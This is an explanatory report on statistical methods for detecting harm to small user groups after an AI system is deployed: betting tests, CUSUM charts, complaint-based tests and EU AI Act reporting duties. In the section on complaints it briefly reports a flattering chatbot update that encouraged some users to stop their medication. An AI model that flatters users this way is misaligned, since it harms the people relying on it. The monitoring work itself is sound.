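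A Bonferroni correction for 20 groups raises the threshold to 400 and the average wait to about 290 labelled conversations. That takes about seven weeks at 40 conversations a week and about seventeen months at 4 a week. About 29 of the 290 would be harmful, roughly twice as many as at the old rate.

The table shows how the wait depends on the size of the rise. In each row, the evaluator watches 20 groups and bets as if the new rate were 10%.

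| True harm rate after the change | Labelled cases before the alarm | At 40 a week | At 4 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1,050 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 10% | 290 | 7 weeks | 17 months |
| 20% | 63 | 11 days | 16 weeks |
| 30% | 35 | 6 days | 9 weeks |

These bets lose money on average when the harm rate is below about 7.2%, so a rise from 5% to 7% might never set off the alarm. The evaluator can split the starting wealth among several gamblers, each betting on a different new rate, and add up their winnings. This detects a change to any one of those rates somewhat more slowly but catches a wider range of changes.

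### CUSUM charts

A simple betting test works badly if the harm rate rises after a long quiet period. Suppose the rate stays at 5% for a year, with 40 cases a week, and then doubles. By then the gambler's wealth is typically less than a trillionth of the starting amount. Winning it back and reaching 20 would take about 46 more weeks. The adjustable bets of Chugg and colleagues reduce this problem by staying small while the two groups look alike.

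The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, solves the problem by forgetting past losses. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, write the rule in a form that makes the link to betting clear:

new score = multiplier for the latest case × the larger of the old score and 1

The multipliers are the same as before, but whenever the score falls below 1, the next bet starts from 1 again, so a quiet year does not delay a later alarm. Evaluators often use logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a running sum that cannot fall below zero.

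Each restart gives the gambler free money, so the game is no longer fair and a false alarm will eventually happen. Evaluators therefore use a different measure of reliability for CUSUM charts, the *average run length*, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. Raising the alarm threshold increases both. If the evaluator knows the old and new rates, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

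In the example with 40 cases a week, a chart with an average run length of two years would detect a doubling after about 160 cases, or four weeks. The chance of a false alarm in the first year would still be almost 40%. Twenty such charts would produce a false alarm about every five weeks between them. To reduce that to one every two years across all 20 groups, each chart would need an average run length of 40 years, and the delay would rise to about 300 cases. The betting test has almost the same delay, but the CUSUM chart would still detect a doubling this quickly after a quiet year.

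*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) includes a method between the two. It divides the starting wealth among gamblers who begin at different times, giving later starters smaller shares, and raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 1/α. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below α, and gamblers who start late have no earlier losses to make up. If the gambler who begins in week s gets a share of 1/(s(s + 1)), a doubling of the harm rate after a year would take about 13 weeks to detect.

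### Trials of CUSUM monitoring

The KAISEN clinical audit toolkit includes a CUSUM monitor that Roy and colleagues tested on artificial patients. The monitor tracked the gap in error rates between patients with Medicaid or no insurance and those with commercial insurance. It calculated the gap for 1,200 patients at a time and added any excess over the normal gap, minus a small allowance, to a running total.

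The researchers simulated 16 diseases in each of three artificial cohorts, for 48 runs in total. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients. The first eight windows established the normal gap, and the alarm threshold was a multiple of the gap's standard deviation over those windows. From window 20, the model missed disease increasingly often in the disadvantaged group.

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average run length |
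|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

With a higher threshold, the monitor raised far fewer false alarms and missed only a few more shifts. But Roy and colleagues caution that the delays exclude shifts the monitor missed altogether. The errors also depended heavily on the cohort. At the middle threshold, one cohort produced all 27 false alarms and another had seven of the eight missed shifts. A threshold that works for one population may therefore fail for another, and the researchers recommend no default.

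Eight windows are probably too few to estimate the normal gap. The gap varied by about 0.05 from window to window, so an average over eight has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance of 0.005. If the estimate is too low by that much, the monitor's total will gradually rise and eventually cause a false alarm. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes a way to detect a change between two unknown rates without relying on a short baseline.

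The monitored group was also large, at about 30% of patients. With a delay of 2.5 windows, the model had scored about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The same monitor would need about 90,000 patients to collect as many cases from a group that made up 1% of them. Roy and colleagues call this part of KAISEN an initial probe and say that results on artificial data do not establish clinical validity.

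*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) added a CUSUM stage to a pipeline that adjusts models' decision thresholds to make outcomes more equal between groups. The monitor adds up how far the gap in positive predictions exceeds 0.11 and raises an alarm when the total passes 0.1. After adjusting 21 combinations of model and dataset, Narla simulated the gap gradually returning 60% of the way to its original size.

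The monitor flagged nine of the 21 almost immediately, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.1. It flagged five more seven or eight steps into the simulated decline, and it never flagged the other seven. One of those seven reached a gap of about 0.13, but too late for the total to pass the threshold. Narla set the size of each decline, so the trial doesn't measure how often fairness deteriorates in real products.

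Tiny groups could also set off the monitor. In census data with 20,000 test records, one adjusted model had a gap of 0.373, which fell to 0.078 when Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 records. So a few dozen people had caused an alarm about the whole model. Leaving out small groups prevents such alarms, but any minimum group size can hide harm to the people it excludes.

### Choosing groups and pooling their cases

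A developer can monitor many groups without making each test much slower, because the wait grows with the logarithm of the alarm threshold. Going from 20 groups to 1,000 raises the average wait to detect a doubling of the harm rate from about 290 cases to 480. Labeling is the larger burden, since 1,000 groups with 40 cases each per week would need 40,000 labels a week if the groups don't overlap.

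The evaluator can give some groups a larger share of the 5% false-alarm allowance than others. A group that faces an especially serious harm could get half of it, and its average wait would fall to about 180 cases. The evaluator must choose the groups and their allowances before monitoring starts. For a group found by searching past data, the monitor should use only later cases.

For a group with 4 cases a week, waiting to accumulate a month's cases before running a betting test or a CUSUM chart only adds delay, because both can update after every case. Pooling similar groups can speed up detection. If the harm rate doubles in ten groups with 4 cases a week each, a combined monitor gets 40 cases a week and needs weeks instead of more than a year to detect the change. But if the rate doubles in only one of the ten, the combined rate rises from 5% to just 5.5%, which the monitor would probably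 miss. Running the combined monitor alongside a separate one for each group requires no extra labels.

Evaluators can also lose time by making too few assumptions. Behera and Payal built a monitor that calculates a range for each group's harm rate after every case. It approves the system if every range is below a limit, stops it if any range is above the limit, and otherwise reports that it cannot decide. After n cases from one of G groups, the margin on each side is:

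√(ln(2G × n(n + 1) / α) / 2n)

This margin holds for any harm rate and any number of looks, but it is very wide. With 20 groups and α = 5%, it is 10 percentage points after 1,000 cases. In simulations with a 15% limit, Behera and Payal varied the size of the rare group, the distance of its harm rate from the limit, and the share of missing outcomes. Only four of 18 combinations gave reliable answers within 20,000 observations. The smallest group, at 2% of the population, would have about 400 cases by then, and the margin would be about 14 points even with only two groups to watch.

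### When outcomes arrive late or never

An evaluator can judge a chat assistant's reply as soon as it appears, but some harms take longer to show. Someone who follows bad loan advice may not miss a payment for months. If outcomes arrive after 90 days, the seven-week wait becomes about 20 weeks.

Harmful outcomes may also become known sooner than harmless ones. In fraud detection, a customer may report a false charge within days, but the bank must wait for complaints before it assumes that other charges are genuine. The harm rate among the newest cases with known outcomes will then look unusually high. To avoid this, the evaluator can wait until every case in a batch has reached a fixed age before adding the batch to the monitor.

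While they wait for confirmed outcomes, developers sometimes watch for indirect signs, such as changes in the kinds of cases that reach the system. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this on about 590,000 card transactions, with simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The indirect signs revealed every simulated change that affected the transactions themselves, but none of the changes in which the transactions looked the same and their features had a different link to fraud. Similarly, if an update makes an assistant give worse answers to the same questions, monitoring only the questions won't detect the decline.

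Missing outcomes are harder to handle than late ones. Suppose a group's harm rate rises from 5% to 10%, but half of the harmed users leave before anyone records the outcome. For every 100 users, the monitor records 5 harmful outcomes and 90 harmless ones, so the measured rate is 5.3%, barely above the original 5%. Behera and Payal's guarantee assumes that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm, which their monitor can't check. An evaluator can at least track the share of missing outcomes in each group and try to contact a random sample of those who left. Complaints may arrive sooner, but tests run on them also respond to changes in who complains.

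### When the users change and the system does not

A group's harm rate can rise even if the system behaves as before. Suppose 90% of a group's conversations are routine, with a 3% harm rate, and 10% are about a crisis, with a 23% harm rate. The group's overall harm rate is 5%. If an economic downturn raises the share of crisis conversations to 35%, and the harm rate for each kind of conversation stays the same, the overall rate doubles to 10%.

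The alarm would be correct, because more people are being hurt, but undoing the latest update would not help. To separate the two causes, the evaluator can recalculate the rate using the original mix of 90% routine and 10% crisis conversations. If this adjusted rate is still 5%, the change in conversations explains the rise. The evaluator can also send a fixed set of old messages to the current system and compare the new replies with the earlier ones. Monitoring both the adjusted and raw rates also helps the evaluator notice when the system is getting worse, since an influx of easy conversations can hide the decline in the raw rate.

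Changing the AI judge can cause the same confusion. If the developer switches to a stricter one, harm seems to rise in every group at once. Comparing each group with everyone else removes much of this effect, unless the new judge is stricter about some groups than others.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose separating these questions formally. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had plans for monitoring after release. Hospitals often check average performance by hand and only occasionally, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices.

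Under the proposal, a hospital would first test whether the patients, or the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes, had changed since release. If so, it would test whether performance had fallen by more than a tolerated amount, and then look for the patients most affected. Each test would have a stated error rate, which would make the results easier for a regulator to assess than a clinician's impression.

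The order of the tests is the weak point for small groups. A change that affects 1% of patients barely alters the data as a whole, so the first test could easily miss it and the hospital would never run the second. Dolin and colleagues also suggest testing whether errors have shifted toward particular kinds of patients. This could find harm that leaves the average unchanged, but it needs confirmed outcomes for enough of those patients. The researchers list scarce outcome data, gradual declines and identifying affected groups as open problems. Their proposal covers predictive models, and they leave chatbots and other generative systems to future work.

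## Using complaints and incident reports to find harmed groups

A monitor counts only harms that someone has defined and that show up in its data. Users and their relatives can report harms that nobody thought to define, or that happen after a conversation ends and never appear in its log.

Users' complaints helped to expose the flattering GPT-4o update that had passed OpenAI's tests. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* how people posted examples online, including some in which the chatbot encouraged users to stop taking their medication, until OpenAI noticed that many users had the same problem. This failure was unusually easy to notice because it seemed to affect everyone and the examples were funny or shocking enough to spread. Posts about a failure that affects a small group may never become popular enough to be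 noticed in this way.

The researchers therefore propose permanent reporting systems, where people report bad experiences with one particular AI system and an administrator looks for patterns. In one of their examples, the AI system is a tool that writes up medical appointments. A single complaint about a wrong prescription could be a fluke, but many complaints might show that the tool makes mistakes when patients have to take a medicine on a schedule.

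### Why the number of reports misleads

To file a report, a person has to notice the harm, connect it to the AI system, know where to complain and expect complaining to help. People differ in how likely they are to get through each of these steps. Someone who has been convinced of a delusion by a chatbot is unlikely to complain about it, and someone with limited English may not find the complaint form.

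Suppose an AI assistant has a million users, and 1% of them belong to a small group. The assistant harms 5% of the group and 2% of everyone else. If 2% of the harmed group members complain, compared with 10% of the other harmed users, the developer receives 10 complaints from the group and 1,980 from everyone else. The group then accounts for only 0.5% of complaints, half its share of users, even though its members are 2.5 times as likely to be harmed.

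Complaints can also make a harm look more common than it is. Some reports are mistaken, and news coverage of a problem may lead more people to recognise and report it, so complaints can rise while the harm rate stays the same.

### How drug regulators compare reports

Drug regulators face the same difficulties with voluntary reports of side effects. They often don't know how many patients had a side effect, so they compare shares of reports, a practice called *disproportionality analysis*. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

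ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the side effect ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 20 of 400 reports about a drug (5%) mention liver damage, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs, the ratio is 5. The ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't estimate the risk of liver damage.

An evaluator can compare groups of users in the same way. Suppose speakers of a dialect file 50 reports about an assistant, 10 of them about dangerous medical advice (20%), and other users file 5,000, including 250 about such advice (5%). The ratio of the two percentages is 4. It would still be about 4 if the dialect speakers were only a tenth as likely to report any problem, because their medical advice reports and their total reports would shrink by the same factor. But the ratio shows only which problems make up an unusual share of a group's reports. If the assistant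 treats the group worse in every way, the ratio for each problem could be 1.

### Testing whether a group files too many reports

A second approach compares a group's share of all reports with its share of users. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, turned this comparison into a test that an evaluator can check after every report. The test flags a group if there is enough evidence that:

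group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

The evaluator chooses β, which is usually above 1 to allow for differences in how readily people report.

To connect reports with harm, the researchers define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the probability that someone reports divided by the probability that they are harmed. A group's overrepresentation among reports is then the product of two factors:

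share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

Relative risk is the group's harm rate divided by the overall harm rate. Relative reporting is the group's report-to-incidence ratio divided by the overall one. If the overrepresentation is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, it follows that:

relative risk ≥ β / b

Suppose a group's share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users, and no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 1.25 times the average. Then the group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average. Evaluators cannot tell from the reports alone whether 1.25 is the right limit.

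Dai and colleagues also derive a bound on the harm rate itself. Let T be how often harmed members of the group report, and F how often unharmed members report, each divided by the average reporting rate of all users:

group's harm rate ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

In their example, β is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, so the assistant harms at least half the group. This bound assumes that harmed members report only twice as often as the average user. When harm is rare, they might report 100 times as often, which would lower the bound to about 0.5%.

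#### A replay of vaccine reports

The researchers tried their method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database. Patients can submit reports to it, and manufacturers and health professionals are required to. Later studies established that young men faced the highest risk, and the researchers wanted to know how soon the reports could have revealed this.

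Three tests processed the 2021 reports in order of arrival and monitored 29 groups defined by age, sex or both. One was a betting test like those in the previous section, with bets on whether the next report would come from a given group. The other two counted each group's reports and flagged the group when the count was far enough above the limit. The stricter of these two is valid at any sample size, while the faster one relies on an approximation that can fail early on. Each test had a 10% allowance for false alarms across all groups.

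All three flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table shows how many reports each test needed.

| Test | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster counting test | 34 (22 February) | 70 (30 March) |
| Betting test | 61 (23 March) | 80 (5 April) |
| Stricter counting test | 69 (28 March) | 111 (20 April) |

At β = 2, the betting test flagged boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, and in about 80 of those orders the test flagged some group within the first 100 reports.

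These results from real reports are encouraging, but the researchers knew which side effect to examine. They suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have prompted someone to look for it. They chose β = 2 by assuming that unharmed people in any group report at most twice as often as the average person. Under that assumption, a flag means only that the group's harm rate is above zero. Myocarditis also occurs without vaccination, so further work would be needed to show that the vaccine caused the extra cases.

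#### A test on mortgage refusals

The second trial used 2019 mortgage data on about 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. Harm meant being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. An earlier investigation had found racial disparities in these loan decisions. Dai and colleagues divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, leaving out groups with less than 0.1% of applicants.

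Nobody had filed reports about these refusals, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. In the most favourable version, the reporting rate fell from 90% among refused applicants with healthy finances to 10% among those with the worst finances. In another, everyone who was refused reported. The third reversed the rates in the first, so most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harm. The average results for the betting test follow.

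| Who reports most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All refused applicants equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(Each average covers 100 random orders. In the first row at β = 1.8, one run did not finish within 40,000 reports.)

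The flagged groups did face higher risks, even when most reports were misleading. The faster counting test was less dependable. With the misleading reports and β = 1.6, the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. A small increase in β can greatly lengthen the wait, so the researchers recommend starting with a low value and retesting the same reports at higher ones. Retesting this way does not invalidate the result.

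But the simulated reporting rates depended only on applicants' finances, so the trial doesn't show what happens when members of one race or age group are reluctant to complain. The simulated rates, 10% to 90%, are also probably much higher than any real complaints system would achieve.

#### The wait for a small group

If two groups are equally overrepresented, these tests flag the larger one first. Suppose an evaluator monitors 29 groups at β = 2 with the same 10% allowance for false alarms. Even with the best fixed bet, it takes about 200 reports to flag a group with 10% of users that files 30% of reports, and about 2,600 to flag a group with 1% of users that files 3%. More extreme harm is easier to find, so if the 1% group filed 10% of reports, about 110 would be enough.

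### What the evaluator must know about the users

The test assumes that the evaluator knows each group's share of the *reference population*, meaning everyone who could have suffered the harm and reported it. Any error in that share affects the result. If 50 of 5,000 surveyed users belong to a group, the group's share is between about 0.8% and 1.3%. If the group files 3% of reports, it could then be overrepresented by a factor of about 2.3 to 4.

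Even official records can be incomplete. US vaccination data reported age and sex separately, so Dai and colleagues estimated the share of vaccinated people who were men aged 18 to 29 by multiplying the share who were men by the share in that age group. This estimate is accurate only if the share of men was about the same at every age. They could not study race or ethnicity because the public VAERS reports didn't include either.

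The developer must also define the group the same way in the reports and in the reference population. People who complain about loan advice often mention their debts, while other users in debt may have no reason to. If the developer counts only users who have mentioned debt, the group will seem smaller than it is, and its share of reports will look too high for its size.

The population must also match the period and the unit of harm. Age groups became eligible for vaccination at different times, so a group's share in May could be wrong for February. Heavy users of a chat assistant have more chances to be harmed. A group with 1% of users but 5% of conversations could file 5% of reports without facing more risk per conversation. To measure that risk, an evaluator should compare the group's share of reports with its share of conversations.

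### Why a harmed group can stay invisible

The test can give a lower limit on a group's risk, but a lack of reports doesn't rule out a high risk. Suppose a group suffers harm at three times the average rate. The table shows how its share of reports would depend on its members' willingness to complain.

| Reports per harmed person, relative to average | Share of reports ÷ share of users | Could a test at β = 1.75 flag the group? |
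|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | No |
| 1/3 | 1 | No |
| 1/10 | 0.3 | No |

In the last two rows, collecting more reports would only make the evaluator more confident that the group was not overrepresented, which is true but doesn't show whether the group is safe. Random samples of conversations avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone complaining.

Dai and colleagues treat estimating reporting rates as a separate research problem. A developer could start by finding harmful conversations in a random sample and checking how many in each group led to a complaint. But if only 1% of harmed users complain, 100 harmful conversations would produce about one complaint, which is too few to compare groups. The developer might learn more by asking a sample of each group's members whether they have had a bad experience and whether they reported it, but this would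 still miss harm that people don't recognise.

### Whether existing channels allow rates by group

Most existing channels for reporting AI problems do not provide how many members of a group used the system or how many of them were harmed.

#### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories, and the MIT AI Risk Repository adds categories to recorded incidents. As Dai, Raji and colleagues point out, most entries are news events that could involve any AI system. One entry concerns police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. Analysts can use these databases to count events by type and severity, but not to tell how often a particular system harms a particular group.

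These databases can still suggest which harms to look for. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a system for developers and users to report harms after release. The proposal draws on existing systems, including a confidential aviation safety system run by NASA and a federal portal for vehicle defects. To calculate rates of reported harm by group, developers would also have to disclose how many people in each group use their products.

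#### Reports within a product

Developers are better placed because they can link a report to a conversation and know how many people use the product. They could therefore calculate reports per user, but they usually don't know which groups those users belong to. They could add an optional question about group membership to the complaint form and ask a random sample of users the same question. The two counts would then use the same definition of each group, although people might be more willing to answer when they have a complaint.

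Organisations that buy AI systems can also collect reports. A hospital with an AI note-taking tool may already have patients' ages, sexes and languages on file, so it could compare the number of reports with the number of appointments for each group.

Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a public reporting system for AI and knew of none like it in mainstream use. Bug bounties, which reward people for finding flaws, usually lead developers to fix each flaw separately, without looking for patterns across reports.

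#### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life. Its text, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, does not mention breaking results down by group. But the data must allow the provider to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, which include measures against bias, so a regulator could argue that some breakdown is necessary. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could settle whether a breakdown is required.

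Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example.

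The draft form for these reports, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has a field for the estimated number of users affected, but none for the total number of users or the groups they belong to. A provider could add both to the written description. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not published the final guidance as of July 2026.

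Even a better reporting form would not help if nobody recognised the incident. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from a small group and 5% of other qualified applicants. Each rejection could look like an ordinary mistake, so the provider would have to calculate error rates by group to know there was anything to report.

#### Complaints from individuals

Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. Most complainants know only about their own case, but a complaint could lead an authority to obtain the missing numbers. Under the EU's 2026 Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. The Office can act on a complaint before opening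 a formal investigation, and it can order a company to keep data and give access to its system.

Public bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can also request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. But these bodies can't calculate a group's harm rate if the company never recorded who belonged to the group.

#### When the duties apply

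The Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72, 73 or 85 by name. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* therefore lists the monitoring and incident duties as applying from that date for high-risk systems in certain regulated products.

But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, the same dates as the duty to test for bias. Articles 72 and 73 will therefore probably have little practical effect until then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 85 is not limited to high-risk systems, so people can already complain about breaches of the rules in force.

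An ordinary chat assistant is usually not a high-risk system, but if the model behind it is classed as posing systemic risk, Article 55 requires the model's provider to report serious incidents. The Commission published a separate form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. This duty also covers individual serious incidents, so it does not require a provider to check whether an assistant harms one group more often than others.

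## Interpreting a difference between groups and deciding what to do

A test, a monitor or a set of complaints can show that a group's measured harm rate is higher than everyone else's, but not why. The evaluator needs to find the cause because different causes need different fixes. For example, retraining the system won't help if the labels were wrong.

| Possible explanation | What points to it |
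|---|---|
| Chance | The gap disappears in a fresh sample from the group |
| A different mix of cases | The gap disappears among cases of the same kind and difficulty |
| Noisy or biased outcome labels | The gap changes when people who don't know which group a case came from judge it again |
| Selection into the data | The gap changes in a random sample that includes the people who were missing |
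| A real failure of the system | The gap survives the other checks and also appears between matched controls |

Several of these can apply at once. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) notes that a single cause rarely explains a disparity in every subpopulation, so an evaluator who finds one cause should keep looking.

### Holding the difficulty of cases fixed

The table shows an invented assistant that does worse on hard questions than on simple ones.

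| | Harm rate, simple questions | Harm rate, hard questions | Share of questions that are hard | Overall harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 2% | 20% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Carers | 2% | 20% | 40% | 9.2% |
| Dialect speakers | 3% | 30% | 2% | 3.5% |

The assistant harms carers more than twice as often as most users, but the gap disappears when the evaluator compares questions of equal difficulty. Dialect speakers have a slightly lower overall harm rate than most users only because they ask few hard questions. The assistant harms them 50% more often than most users on both easy and hard questions.

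This pattern is known as Simpson's paradox. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes a famous example from the University of California, Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in 1973. Yet women had the higher acceptance rate in most of the departments the paper shows. Men and women tended to apply to different departments.

The paradox can also hide harm in language models. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to reduce one kind of bias made others worse. An analysis that ignored context found no such effect, but separating the questions by context revealed significantly worse results for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous contexts.

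An evaluator can split any gap into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to performance:

gap = (others' rate at the group's mix − others' actual rate) + (group's rate − others' rate at the group's mix)

If most users asked hard questions as rarely as dialect speakers do, their harm rate would be 2.36%. The gap for dialect speakers is therefore (2.36 − 3.80) + (3.54 − 2.36), or −1.44 + 1.18 = −0.26 points. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) traces this approach to economists who study income gaps, and notes that many versions lack confidence intervals. Small groups need these intervals because, in a sample of 1,000 conversations with dialect speakers, only 20 would contain hard questions, so the 30% figure would be based on six harmful replies.

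The method also depends on a fair measure of difficulty. Test designers look for *differential item functioning*, where people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. This is a reason to inspect the question but doesn't prove that it is unfair (*Differential Item Functioning*, 2026). *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied the idea to language models. On a set of mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the questions tested were significantly easier or harder in another language than in English. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a translated question is as hard as the original.

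Some adjustments hide the harm that evaluators are trying to measure. If an assistant misunderstands dialect speakers, their conversations will run longer because they have to repeat themselves. Comparing only conversations of equal length would miss part of this failure. Evaluators should adjust for what the user brought to the conversation, such as the subject of the first message, and not for anything that the assistant's replies could have changed.

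### Faulty labels and missing people

Biased labels can make a gap between groups seem to shrink while it grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline parts of an image after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. When the corruption in a set of face photographs rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

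More data won't necessarily help. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels made models considerably more unfair than having too few examples from a group did, so collecting more cases labelled by the same faulty process would be a poor remedy. For AI judges, *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes techniques from educational testing that can show whether a judge rates some groups more harshly than others.

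Selection is harder to detect, because the evidence is missing from the data. For example, two groups might each have a true harm rate of 10%. If a dataset keeps 80% of harmless cases from both groups, but 50% of harmful cases from the first and 25% from the second, the measured rates will be 6.5% and 3.4%. Weighting can't correct this without outside information about the missing cases, and the same is true of conversations reviewed because of a complaint.

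### Why equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness

Those selection rates come from a simulation by Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They mainly argue that when the data have no selection problem, even the best possible model will usually perform unequally across groups whose circumstances differ.

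Suppose a medical test can't identify a disease with certainty. Patients with a borderline result have a 50% chance of having the disease, and patients with a clear result have a 5% chance. Even the best model that sees only the result will misdiagnose half of the borderline patients and 5% of the others. If 30% of one group and 10% of another are borderline, the error rates will be 18.5% and 9.5%. The model treats patients with the same result alike, so the gap comes from the difference in the patients' health. That difference may itself be due to poverty or poor access to care.

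Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams of what influences what, to work out which differences between groups could explain a gap. The simplest cases are:

| Type of difference | What differs between the groups | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | People's characteristics, but not how these affect the outcome | The characteristics |
| Label shift | How common the outcome is, but not how it shows itself | The outcome |
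| Outcome shift | How characteristics affect the outcome | Neither is enough |
| Presentation shift | How the same condition shows itself | Neither is enough |

(The table assumes that the model doesn't use group membership.)

The borderline patients are an example of covariate shift. Presentation shift would occur if a crisis were equally common in two groups but one group described it in words that a model rarely sees. Comparing only people in crisis would still show a gap, because the model is worse at recognising that group's distress. For outcome and presentation shift, the researchers show that using group membership can improve a model. If the model then predicts as well as possible for each group, differences in people's risk scores explain the remaining gap.

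#### The proposed remedies

The researchers recommend reporting ordinary results for each group alongside a *controlled evaluation*:

T = group's actual result − whole population's result, reweighted to the group's mix

For a 1% group, T is almost the same as the performance part of the gap in the earlier example, so it would be about zero for carers and 1.2 points for dialect speakers. The weights are proportional to the chance that a case with given characteristics belongs to the group. This suits small groups because it relies mostly on the many cases from other users. Reweighting the group to match the population could give very large weights to a few unusual members.

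A second check is whether a given risk score means the same thing in every group. Among people to whom a model assigns a 20% risk, about 20% in each group should have the outcome. In Pfohl and colleagues' earlier hospital study, the model ranked Black patients by risk about as well as it ranked patients overall, but its probabilities were less accurate for them, with an average error of 0.65 percentage points compared with 0.27 overall.

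The 2025 paper tried the controlled evaluation on US census data. People's characteristics explained much of the difference between racial and ethnic groups for a model that predicted high income. For a model that predicted enrolment in public health insurance, those characteristics generally did not explain much of the difference, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

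A T of zero doesn't show that a system is harmless, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. A bad model can be equally bad for everyone with the same characteristics. The assistant in the first example might fail on hard questions because its developer neglected them, and carers would bear most of the harm. The theory also concerns models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to chat assistants only by analogy.

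Evidence from medical images suggests that case mix explains some gaps but not all. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched chest X-rays for groups in which a model for detecting enlarged hearts performed poorly. Across groups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%. In one group, the condition was uncommon, yet the model was about 10 points less accurate than for other patients. But only one group in all the experiments differed significantly in AUC, which doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

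### The case for protecting a harmed group whatever the cause

Critics object that adjusting for existing differences treats those differences as acceptable. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) calls a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that perfectly reproduces its target labels always passes. If the labels are past hiring decisions, a model could copy all of the managers' prejudices and still pass. The paper classifies 13 of 20 common measures as bias preserving.

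One proposal is to ask whether a significant disparity exists, and then whether it is justified. In EU law, once a claimant shows apparent indirect discrimination, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation, which must disprove the disparity or show that its practice was a necessary and proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. A developer who adopted this rule would have to defend the case-mix explanation before using it to close the investigation.

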